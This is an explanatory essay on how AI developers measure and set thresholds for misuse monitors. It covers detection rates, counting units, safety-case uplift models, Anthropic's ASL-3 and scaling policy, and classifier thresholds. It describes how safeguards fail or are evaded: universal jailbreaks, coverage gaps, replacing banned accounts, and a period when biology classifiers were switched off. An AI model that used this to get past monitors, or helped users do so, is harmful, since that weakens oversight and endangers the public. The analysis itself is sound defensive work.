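# Acceptable detection rates and tolerated failures in monitoring AI systems for misuse

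## What does a misuse monitor do, and what counts as a miss?

Companies that offer AI models screen their traffic for misuse by people who want help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The definition excludes harm that a model causes by acting against its developer's intent, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

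A misuse monitor is any automated or human check that looks for misuse, before or after an answer reaches the user. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring as two jobs, detecting that somebody is trying to reach a dangerous capability and responding so that they cannot use it to cause severe harm. A company that detects misuse well but responds badly can still have a high detection rate.

No monitor catches all misuse, so a company has to decide how many misses it can accept, find out how many it has, and work out which ones point to a fault in the screening programme itself. Before doing this, it has to decide whether to count messages, conversations, people, or plots to do harm.

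### The layers, in order

The earliest barrier to misuse in an exchange between a user and a model is the model's own training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview from an industry body of AI developers, says that developers usually show the model examples of good refusals and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This works often but not always. Some users try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the company released GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the set consists of attacks, the remaining 8.5% does not show how often harmful requests succeed in ordinary use.

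A refusal alone is also not a detection, because nobody at the company learns that the user tried unless another layer records the attempt.

Classifiers come next. These are models that score how likely text or activity is to be harmful. They score the user's message, the AI's answer or both, and if a score passes the alarm threshold, the system blocks or flags the exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as standard for frontier models, the most capable available, because refusal training is not robust enough to prevent all misuse.

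Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built a misuse monitor for its Claude models. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that could be legitimate but bears on the threat. They generated artificial prompts and answers for each group, then trained language models on them to block the harmful kind. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons. A request for help with a computer intrusion would not have counted as a miss, because a company's detection rate covers only the kinds of misuse its monitor was built to detect.

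Some developers add probes, which are small classifiers that use little computing time because they score the model's internal activations instead of its text. A flag can also lead to something other than a refusal. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that when the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model detect cyber use, the system switches to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Offline monitors review conversations after the user has the answer, so they cannot block it. They can use more time and computing power than real-time classifiers, and Anthropic reports that they perform better as a result. Within privacy and data-retention limits, the company uses them to count how often harmful exchanges get past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless ones. Review can also extend across several conversations, as OpenAI has done for high-risk users. A real-time classifier can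 therefore miss an exchange that an offline monitor catches a day later, when the user has already had the answer for a day. Because of this difference, any detection rate has to be quoted with the layer it refers to.

Human reviewers handle cases where the automated layers are unsure. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess flagged content when the classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complicated. The Frontier Model Forum thinks human reviewers may be better at ambiguous cases and harder to exploit, at least for now. But human reviewers are slow, and users may not want strangers to read their conversations.

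The company's response depends on how serious the misuse looks. It can end the session, ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. It can also set stricter limits for individual users. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting access for users who often set off monitors, and OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

### The basic rates

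Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. The numbers are invented, and round so that the arithmetic stays easy. Suppose also that its monitor screens all of them, catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand. A day's traffic then looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (caught) | 10,000 (false positives) | 10,009 |
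| Not flagged | 1 (miss) | 9,989,990 | 9,989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here one in a million. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The one harmful case that the monitor screened but did not flag is a miss, or false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 9 out of 10,009, or about 0.09%.

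A reviewer who opened every flag would read about 1,100 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, because harmful exchanges are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless exchanges, the same monitor would flag 4,500 harmful ones and 5 harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9%.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. It avoids the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because misuse is rare in practice but common in benchmarks. The paper counts whole transcripts, but if a company ran a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate on every exchange in the running example, it would get a million false flags a day. A good benchmark result at that rate may not hold on live traffic.

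Precision is also much easier to measure than the detection rate. Staff can read a sample of flagged exchanges and count the harmful ones. To measure the detection rate, they also need the number in the "not flagged, harmful" cell, and in the running example that is a single exchange among almost 10 million harmless ones. The main validation in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users who mistreat chatbots, sampled only turns that the detectors had flagged, so it gave a good estimate of precision but none of the detection rate. When a person then read 29 unflagged turns, 4 were missed cases, but the sample was so small that the true share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 30.6%. In the running example, where missed cases are far rarer, reading 29 unflagged exchanges would almost certainly find none.

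The table leaves out traffic that the monitor never screened. Coverage is the share of traffic that the monitor screens. Suppose coverage drops to 90%, and harmful exchanges are spread evenly across screened and unscreened traffic. Of the 100 harmful exchanges that arrive over ten days, the monitor catches 81, misses 9 and never screens the other 10. The detection rate on screened traffic is still 90%, but the company has caught only 81% of all harmful exchanges. An even spread is an optimistic assumption, because people who mean harm have a reason to look for unscreened routes.

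Whether a monitor has missed something depends on which exchanges people decide to count as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such decision. The company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it to trigger on many fewer benign requests, while still generally triggering on harmful ones and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The same borderline exchange can therefore be a miss under one version of the rules and a correct pass under the next.

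### What to count

For the most serious harms, a single exchange is probably the wrong unit for counting misses. Anthropic concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that most of the ways a model could contribute to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon involve long processes and repeated interactions, so it did not design its protections to stop every fact from getting out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that an attacker seeking to cause biological or chemical harm would need tailored help across many steps, so the company worries less about one response getting past one layer of protection.

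OpenAI assesses cyberattack risk at the level of the operation or campaign, because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. In such a case, the project may be harmful even though no single exchange is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) likewise labels its cases by the actor behind them.

The choice of unit can change the detection rate a great deal. Go back to the ten harmful exchanges, and suppose a weaker monitor that flags only three. The ten belong to two projects. One project uses two accounts and the other uses one, and between them they hold five conversations. Count a unit as caught if the monitor flags any part of it. The result then depends on where the three flags fall:

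| Unit | Number | Caught if the flags fall in three conversations, across both projects | Caught if all three fall in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| Conversation | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) |
| Account | 3 | 2 (67%) | 1 (33%) |
| Project | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 (50%) |

A company that quoted "100%" and one that quoted "20%" could be running monitors with the same detection rate per exchange.

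A monitor's chance of flagging a long project at least once can't be calculated from its per-exchange detection rate alone, because the chances of a flag on each exchange are not independent. If each exchange had an independent 30% chance of being flagged, a project of ten exchanges would escape entirely only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). But a person with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field, may get the tenth request through as easily as the first if the jailbreak also defeats the classifiers. Ten exchanges would then give the monitor hardly more of a chance than one. How strongly flags on the same project are correlated has to be measured.

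False flags also accumulate over many exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest account with 1,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Banning accounts after a single flag would catch more misuse projects, but it would also ban most heavy users. The harm from false alarms is a consideration in setting thresholds.

Whether a flag counts as a catch can also depend on its timing. Pramod and colleagues study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. They count a catch only if the monitor's first flag comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it completes the harmful goal. In their worked example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too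 late, but a plain detection rate would count both as catches. Across 17 monitor configurations, they found that monitors that were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones still timed their flags poorly when the harmful goal was spread over several requests.

### Five ways misuse gets through

People tend to call every failure a miss, but the remedies differ, and so does how one should judge the lapse.

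- A miss is a harmful case that the monitor screened and did not flag.
- A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should stop, and a universal one can open a whole field.
- A coverage gap is traffic that the monitor should have screened and did not.
- A flag nobody acted on is a harmful case that the monitor caught and the company then let continue.
- An exemption is a deliberate decision to spare a vetted user, such as a vaccine researcher, from certain classifiers, and misuse gets through if that user is dishonest or somebody steals the account.

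These failures can overlap. A jailbreak that gets past the model produces misses only if it also gets past the monitor's classifier. A flag that nobody acts on still raises the detection rate, because the monitor caught the case. Coverage gaps are easy to overlook because they do not affect the detection rate on screened traffic.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large miss, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. To look for misuse in those eleven months, Anthropic later had to run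 a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message the contractors had sent.

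## How much undetected misuse can be tolerated?

A company can't judge whether its monitor missed too much misuse until it has decided how much it would accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and that good choices can make the risks very small but never quite zero. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if this is true, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. "Very small" is too vague to check a monitor against, so someone has to put a number on the acceptable harm first.

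### From a risk limit to a detection rate

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for some serious harm (these numbers are invented too). Each has a 1% chance of success, and each success does 500 units of damage, where a unit might be a death or a million dollars. The expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × 500, or 500 units a year. If the risk threshold, the maximum expected harm that the developer or a regulator will allow, is 50 units a year, the developer has to stop at least 90% of the attempts.

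More generally, if N people try, each succeeds with probability p and does damage D, and the limit is L, the company has to stop at least this share of attempts:

1 − L / (N × p × D)

The remainder, 10% in the example, is the tolerable miss rate. Ten attempts a year get past the monitor by design, so finding one of them doesn't show that the screening programme has failed.

The limit of 50 units is an expected average, and the damage in any one year will be either zero or well above 50. If ten attempts get through and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is about a 90% chance of no damage and a 10% chance of at least one success, each doing 500 units of damage. If a company stopped only half the attempts, its expected damage would be five times the limit, but it would still have a 60% chance of a year with no damage. So a year without a successful attack is weak evidence that a monitor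 is good enough.

To stop 90% of misuse attempts, a company has to screen the traffic, detect the misuse and act in time. If the monitor screens 95% of harmful traffic and the company acts in time on 95% of correct flags, the monitor has to detect 99.7% of the harmful traffic it screens (0.9 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.95). If it screens less than 90% of harmful traffic, no detection rate is high enough.

### Many requests or one answer

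Most of the attempts that worry developers involve many requests, so the monitor has many chances to catch them. If it catches each request independently with probability d, it catches a person at least once in n requests with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. With 20% detection per request and 20 requests, that probability would be 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, well above the 90% target.

The fewer answers a harm requires, the less repetition helps:

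| Answers the harm requires | Share of people caught at 20% per request | Rate per request needed to catch 90% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 49% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 11% |

For a harm that needs one answer, an offline monitor prevents nothing, however many requests it catches.

The figures in the table hold only if each request has an independent chance of being caught. A monitor could instead always catch a fifth of the people and never catch the rest, because the rest know a trick that works every time. It would also catch 20% of requests on average, but over 20 requests it would catch only 20% of the people, while the independent monitor would catch 99%. Real monitors probably fall somewhere between the two. If one person in ten has such a trick, and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each request from the others, it catches 89% of people over 20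 requests. The company would then gain more by looking for the trick than by making the monitor more sensitive to ordinary requests, since catching everyone without the trick would only raise the total to 90%.

The arithmetic so far also applies only if being caught ends the attempt. Suppose instead that a person who is caught loses only their account, and can open another and carry on. To get 20 answers past a monitor that catches a fifth of requests, they will lose five accounts on average. Replacing those accounts delays them by less than an hour if each takes ten minutes to open, but by five weeks if identity checks make each one take a week, and some people will give up when faced with the longer delay.

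### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases its whole risk estimate on the time that misusers lose to safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated threshold. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model could do real damage without safeguards. It covers only novices, defined as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

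At its centre is an "uplift model". Uplift is the extra harm that people can do with the AI system compared with doing without it. The inputs are:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts, and *D*, the expected damage from each success
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend
- *p_none(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* with no assistant
- *p_pre(t)*, the same chance with an unprotected assistant
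- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant
- *E(r)*, the total time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards

Experts on the threat estimate the first three lines. For *p_pre* and *Q*, they also draw on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. To estimate *E(r)*, the developer pays a red team to defeat the safeguards and records how long each person takes. The developer doesn't ban red-team accounts during this exercise. Instead, it runs a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account, uses the result to estimate how much time bans would have added, and adds that to each person's time.

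Four equations turn these inputs into expected harm:

```
U = R_post − R_none                         (1)
R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt        (2)
R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt        (3)
p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)             (4)
```

*R_none* is the expected harm with no assistant, *R_post* is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant, and the uplift *U* is *R_post* minus *R_none*. Each integral averages the chance of success over how long different novices persist. The paper's Equation 2 has *p_pre* where the definitions require *p_none*, which looks like a mistake. With *p_pre*, the equation would give the expected harm from an assistant without safeguards, and the uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards reduced harm.

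Equation 4 accounts for the safeguards. A novice using an unprotected assistant completes *r* requests in *r/Q* days. Safeguards add *E(r)* days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later, or never reaches it if they give up first.

In the earlier example of 100 attempts and 500 units of damage, suppose half the novices give up after 20 days and half after 60, and each day's worth of help takes two extra days of evading safeguards. Novices who work for 60 days then get only 20 days' worth of help, and those who stop after 20 days get less than seven days' worth, which the example treats as useless.

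| | Success if the novice gives up after 20 days | Success if the novice gives up after 60 days | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.2% | 50 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.6% | 1.4% | 500 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0% | 0.6% | 150 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 450 units to 100. With a limit of 50 units, the company still couldn't release the model.

The model gives a developer a tolerable evasion time, and no detection rate appears in its equations. The monitor's misses affect the result only through *E(r)*, so a monitor that catches 99% of test cases adds little if a novice can learn to evade it in an afternoon, while one that catches far fewer may add a lot if each catch delays the novice by a week.

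The model makes six assumptions:

- A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

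Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This seems right for the number of requests per day, which the developer is supposed to set at the highest number a novice could benefit from at any stage. The assumptions about attempts seem less clearly conservative, since one successful attack might inspire others. The two-week minimum is conservative only if nobody can do the harm faster.

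The developer then uses the uplift estimate as part of an argument that the model raises risk only through the pathway the developer has studied, that safeguards and procedures keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The only evidence the paper lists for the uplift model's six assumptions and its parameter values is expert assessment. The mathematics makes the experts' guesses consistent with each other but doesn't show that they are correct.

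### If the safeguards collapse

A red team's result can quickly go out of date because many more people look for jailbreaks once the model is public. So the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with permission to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web. And if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it repairs the safeguards within one month or restricts access.

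Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary and stands in for however long a developer expects to need. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the worst case. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, every novice progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant, starting from the chance of success they had already reached. They run the simulation many times and record how the yearly risk changes. With the paper's example settings, risk climbs quickly and crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

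The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month for repair begins only when the developer learns that risk is rising. If a small group kept the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a one-month repair would come too late. Secrecy would also limit how many people used the jailbreak, which makes this case less serious, but the simulation doesn't model it.

The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves exactly like an unprotected one. The second is that a novice's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when. I find the third hard to believe for a jailbreak that anybody can look up.

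 Easy access would probably draw in people who would otherwise not have tried, and the three months would shrink.

Clymer and colleagues describe a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case depends heavily on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer could deal with the uncertainty by choosing cautious values for every parameter, but it might then keep raising false alarms and burden itself unnecessarily.

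They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, a month's delay would be far too long, and they leave such threats to future work. The case is also harder to make in a field with many routes to harm, because the red team's requests have to represent all of them.

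### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard. The standard required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not specify how robust. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the requirement as finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejected two stricter readings, which would have required it to guard against every path, however unlikely, or to make its safeguards 100% effective.

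When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, it had in mind people with a basic scientific education, perhaps an undergraduate degree. It expects them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which puts them in the bottom row of the table of requests above. To get that many, they need a universal jailbreak that doesn't spoil the answers, which Anthropic calls "highly effective". Such jailbreaks were easy to find and use at the time, and Anthropic wanted to change that. The standard is therefore mostly about one kind of correlated miss, the kind these jailbreaks cause.

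The report contains no target detection rate, but it does include Anthropic's expectation that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". At that rate, a person who needs help on 20 separate days would need 100 to 200 days to get it, and would have to keep finding new jailbreaks as the company closed the old ones. Someone who could get everything in one long session would only have to wait about a week.

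Anthropic was unsure whether a non-expert could use a short session to draw up a plan, then carry it out over months without the model. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that anyone with months to work would gain far more from continuing advice. The report accepts that protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Whether a short session is enough is probably the most important uncertainty in the approach, since the case for tolerating individual misses depends on it.

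The one-in-five-to-ten estimate also depends on quick repairs. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, though a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. For changes that could seriously weaken its argument, it promised corrective action within 30 days, close to the month that Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If its output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful requests, Anthropic considers the situation similar to, but worse than, having a universal jailbreak available.

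### What the current policies ask for

The ASL-3 standard came from an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. That version listed "a high overall recall rate" as one example of what a series of defences might achieve, but gave no figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no detection rate in its table of capabilities and safeguards either. For models that could help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get round the safeguards for long.

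Anthropic plans to keep the classifiers for its own models "at least as robust" as its first ones. This minimum is relative to a past system, so its value depends on how good that system was. The company's red-teaming target was also relative. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them. The company reports that it met the goal on October 6, 2026. A better search for jailbreaks makes *E(r)* more believable, but it doesn't establish how large *E(r)* has to be.

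OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). This broad similarity doesn't show whether either company has committed to a detection rate.

### Total risk or added risk

A developer could limit all the harm people do with its model's help, or only the harm beyond what they would have done with other models and sources. The choice greatly affects the detection rate it needs. In the first example, the expected harm was 500 units and the limit was 50. If a rival's unscreened model would give each person a 0.8% chance of success, and everyone the developer stops switches to it, the developer's model adds only 100 units to the 400 that would have happened anyway. To keep the added harm to 50 units, the developer has to stop half the attempts, rather than the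 90% required by a limit on total harm.

The argument for limiting only the risk a model adds is that a company's safeguards can't prevent harm that would have happened without its model. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this approach in 2026 because, if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

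That argument is serious when applied to pausing development but much weaker when applied to screening, because a company can run a good monitor and still compete. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, though it doubts that this will hold for the stronger safeguards that more capable models need. Some people whom a monitor stops will also fail to switch, and a novice who has to start again with another model loses time.

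Limits on added risk also fail when every company uses them. If five companies offer equally capable models without screening, each can truthfully say that it adds nothing, because its users would go to the other four. Together they are responsible for all of the added harm. Risk can also build up over time. If each new model must add less than 50 units to the risk from the last one, ten models could still add almost 500. In its 2025 report, Anthropic avoided this drift by measuring harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023.

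Anthropic's current policy keeps both measures, total risk and added risk. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors'. If that justification plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. For screening, a limit on total risk seems the better default, and a company that relies on added risk instead should have to defend that exception in public.

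### Harm against lost benefit

Neither kind of limit explains why the figure should be 50 units rather than 10 or 200. One way to choose the figure is to weigh the harm against what people lose when safeguards get stricter. In the running example, raising the share of attempts stopped from 90% to 95% prevents another 25 units of expected harm a year. If the stricter monitor would block medical research worth more than that, the company should keep the current one. If people would lose almost nothing, the company should make the change, even though it is already within its limit.

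Anthropic uses this reasoning. In its 2025 report, it did not interpret the ASL-3 standard as requiring measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits. Under its current policy, Anthropic must state in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and explain why.

The company has a conflict of interest in weighing benefits against harm, because it earns money from the benefits while most of the harm would fall on people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. Outside review would help, but version 3.4 requires a full external review only for highly capable models whose public report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Weighing benefits against harm could also justify almost any amount of harm if the benefits were large enough. A fixed limit on harm would prevent that, and the company could still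 weigh the two below that limit.

### Whether to use numbers at all

All of this depends on estimating the inputs, which Anthropic said in 2025 that nobody could do. It argued that the risk of AI helping people obtain and use such weapons was not yet empirically established, and that there were no solid real-world statistics for calculating it. It therefore set no quantitative target.

The running example shows how much this matters. Keep the damage per success at 500 units and the limit at 50, but let the other two inputs be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

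| Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm | Share the company has to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5 | None |
| 100 | 1% | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50,000 | 99.9% |

Errors of this size are quite possible, because even testing a model may not narrow down the chance of success with its help. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

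So a company that announced a required detection rate of 90% without giving a range would be claiming to know far more than it does. But a company that gives no numbers is still relying on guesses. By releasing a model with a given monitor, it has accepted some level of risk, and unless it writes down its estimates, nobody else can see which one the decision depends on. In the table, changing the inputs changes the result from needing no monitor to needing a nearly perfect one, so research into how many people attempt misuse, and how often they would succeed, may be more useful than a slightly better classifier.

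Anthropic does use some numbers. The version history for its policy describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). A company can also set a detection goal without knowing how many people will attempt misuse, as nuclear inspectors do for the diversion of material. Such a goal doesn't prove that the risk is acceptable, but outsiders can check whether the company meets it. If public universal jailbreaks worked on half the days in a year, outsiders could see that Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten had been wrong. They would find it much harder to tell when an obstacle had stopped being "significant".

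## How are alarm thresholds set, and what do they cost?

Companies set a monitor's alarm threshold somewhere between flagging every exchange, which would catch all misuse, and flagging none, which would never bother an honest user. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more misuse but also flags more harmless exchanges. A company that has worked out the detection rate it needs must therefore also find out whether it can tolerate the resulting false alarms.

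### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The monitor in the running example catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is one point on its curve. The rest of the curve depends on how well the monitor's scores separate the two kinds of exchange.

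Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful ones form another of the same width, just far enough to the right to give 90% detection at 0.1%. With 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, different thresholds would give these results:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per day | Harmful exchanges caught per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
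| 10% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.001% |
| 1% | 98% | 100,000 | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 1,000 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 100 | 5.4 | 5% |

Each extra harmful exchange caught brings more false alarms than the one before. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.001% to 0.01% adds about 450 false alarms per extra exchange caught, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% adds about 110,000.

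Real scores are messier than this. People who know about the monitor will also try to write requests that score low. Their exchanges look more like harmless ones, so the monitor's curve is worse for them than for careless users.

Precision stays low in every row. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At a base rate of one in a million, even perfect detection would barely change the result, because *f* is much larger than *b*. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.00009%, or nine false alarms a day among 10 million exchanges, for half the flags to be correct at 90% detection. The best published refusal rates discussed in this section are about 400 times higher than that.

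### Choosing an operating point

The threshold a company picks gives it an operating point on the curve. If it could put a price on both kinds of error, it would choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per exchange:

cost = b × (1 − d) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − b) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

On the bell curves above, 0.1% is the best false-positive rate if a miss is about 19,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes five minutes of somebody's time, the company is willing to waste about 1,600 hours to avoid one miss. That seems like little time if the missed answer could start an epidemic, but a lot if a person would need dozens of such answers to start one.

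Nobody can reliably price a missed case of misuse, so a company can start from what it is willing to spend on monitoring. At 10 million honest requests a day, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms. If each flag blocks the answer, the company refuses 10,000 honest requests a day. If each flag goes to a human reviewer who can read 200 exchanges a day, the company needs about 50 reviewers. Scoring each exchange also takes computing time. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, screening every exchange with a language model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

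Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic researchers chose thresholds from a budget of refusals. They had one classifier for requests and another for answers, so they tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts without exceeding three limits on false alarms:

- an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
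- 5% on single requests from WildChat
- an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

A company that sets its threshold this way first decides how many false alarms to accept, and the curve then determines its detection rate. The calculation that starts from a risk limit runs in the opposite order. If the company needs 90% detection and its budget allows only 74%, it has to spend more, build a better monitor or restrict the model.

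### Looking at the flags again

A second classifier can often remove false alarms at a lower cost in detection than a higher threshold would. Suppose a slower and more accurate classifier examines the 10,009 exchanges that the monitor flags each day in the running example. It keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Overall detection rate | Precision |
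|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | 10,000 | 90% | 0.09% |
| After the second stage | 8.6 | 100 | 85.5% | 7.9% |

Of the 109 remaining flags, about 8.6 are true alarms, and one reviewer could read all 109. Detection has fallen from 90% to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855), but 99% of the false alarms are gone. Raising the first classifier's threshold until only 100 false alarms were left would have reduced detection to 54%.

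The company can also make the first stage more sensitive, because a first-stage flag no longer blocks anything. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the second stage performs as before. Together they catch 93% of harmful exchanges and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, which is better on both counts than the original single-stage monitor. The second classifier now reads about 100,000 exchanges a day, only about 1% of traffic.

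The second stage can't catch misuse that the first stage missed. It also has to use information that the first stage ignores, because if both classifiers react to the same words, the second will keep most of the first one's false alarms.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic's first published classifiers show how serious the drawbacks of a strict threshold can be. Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to permit and which to restrict. One of them scores each answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

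The developers put robustness ahead of everything else in the prototype, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

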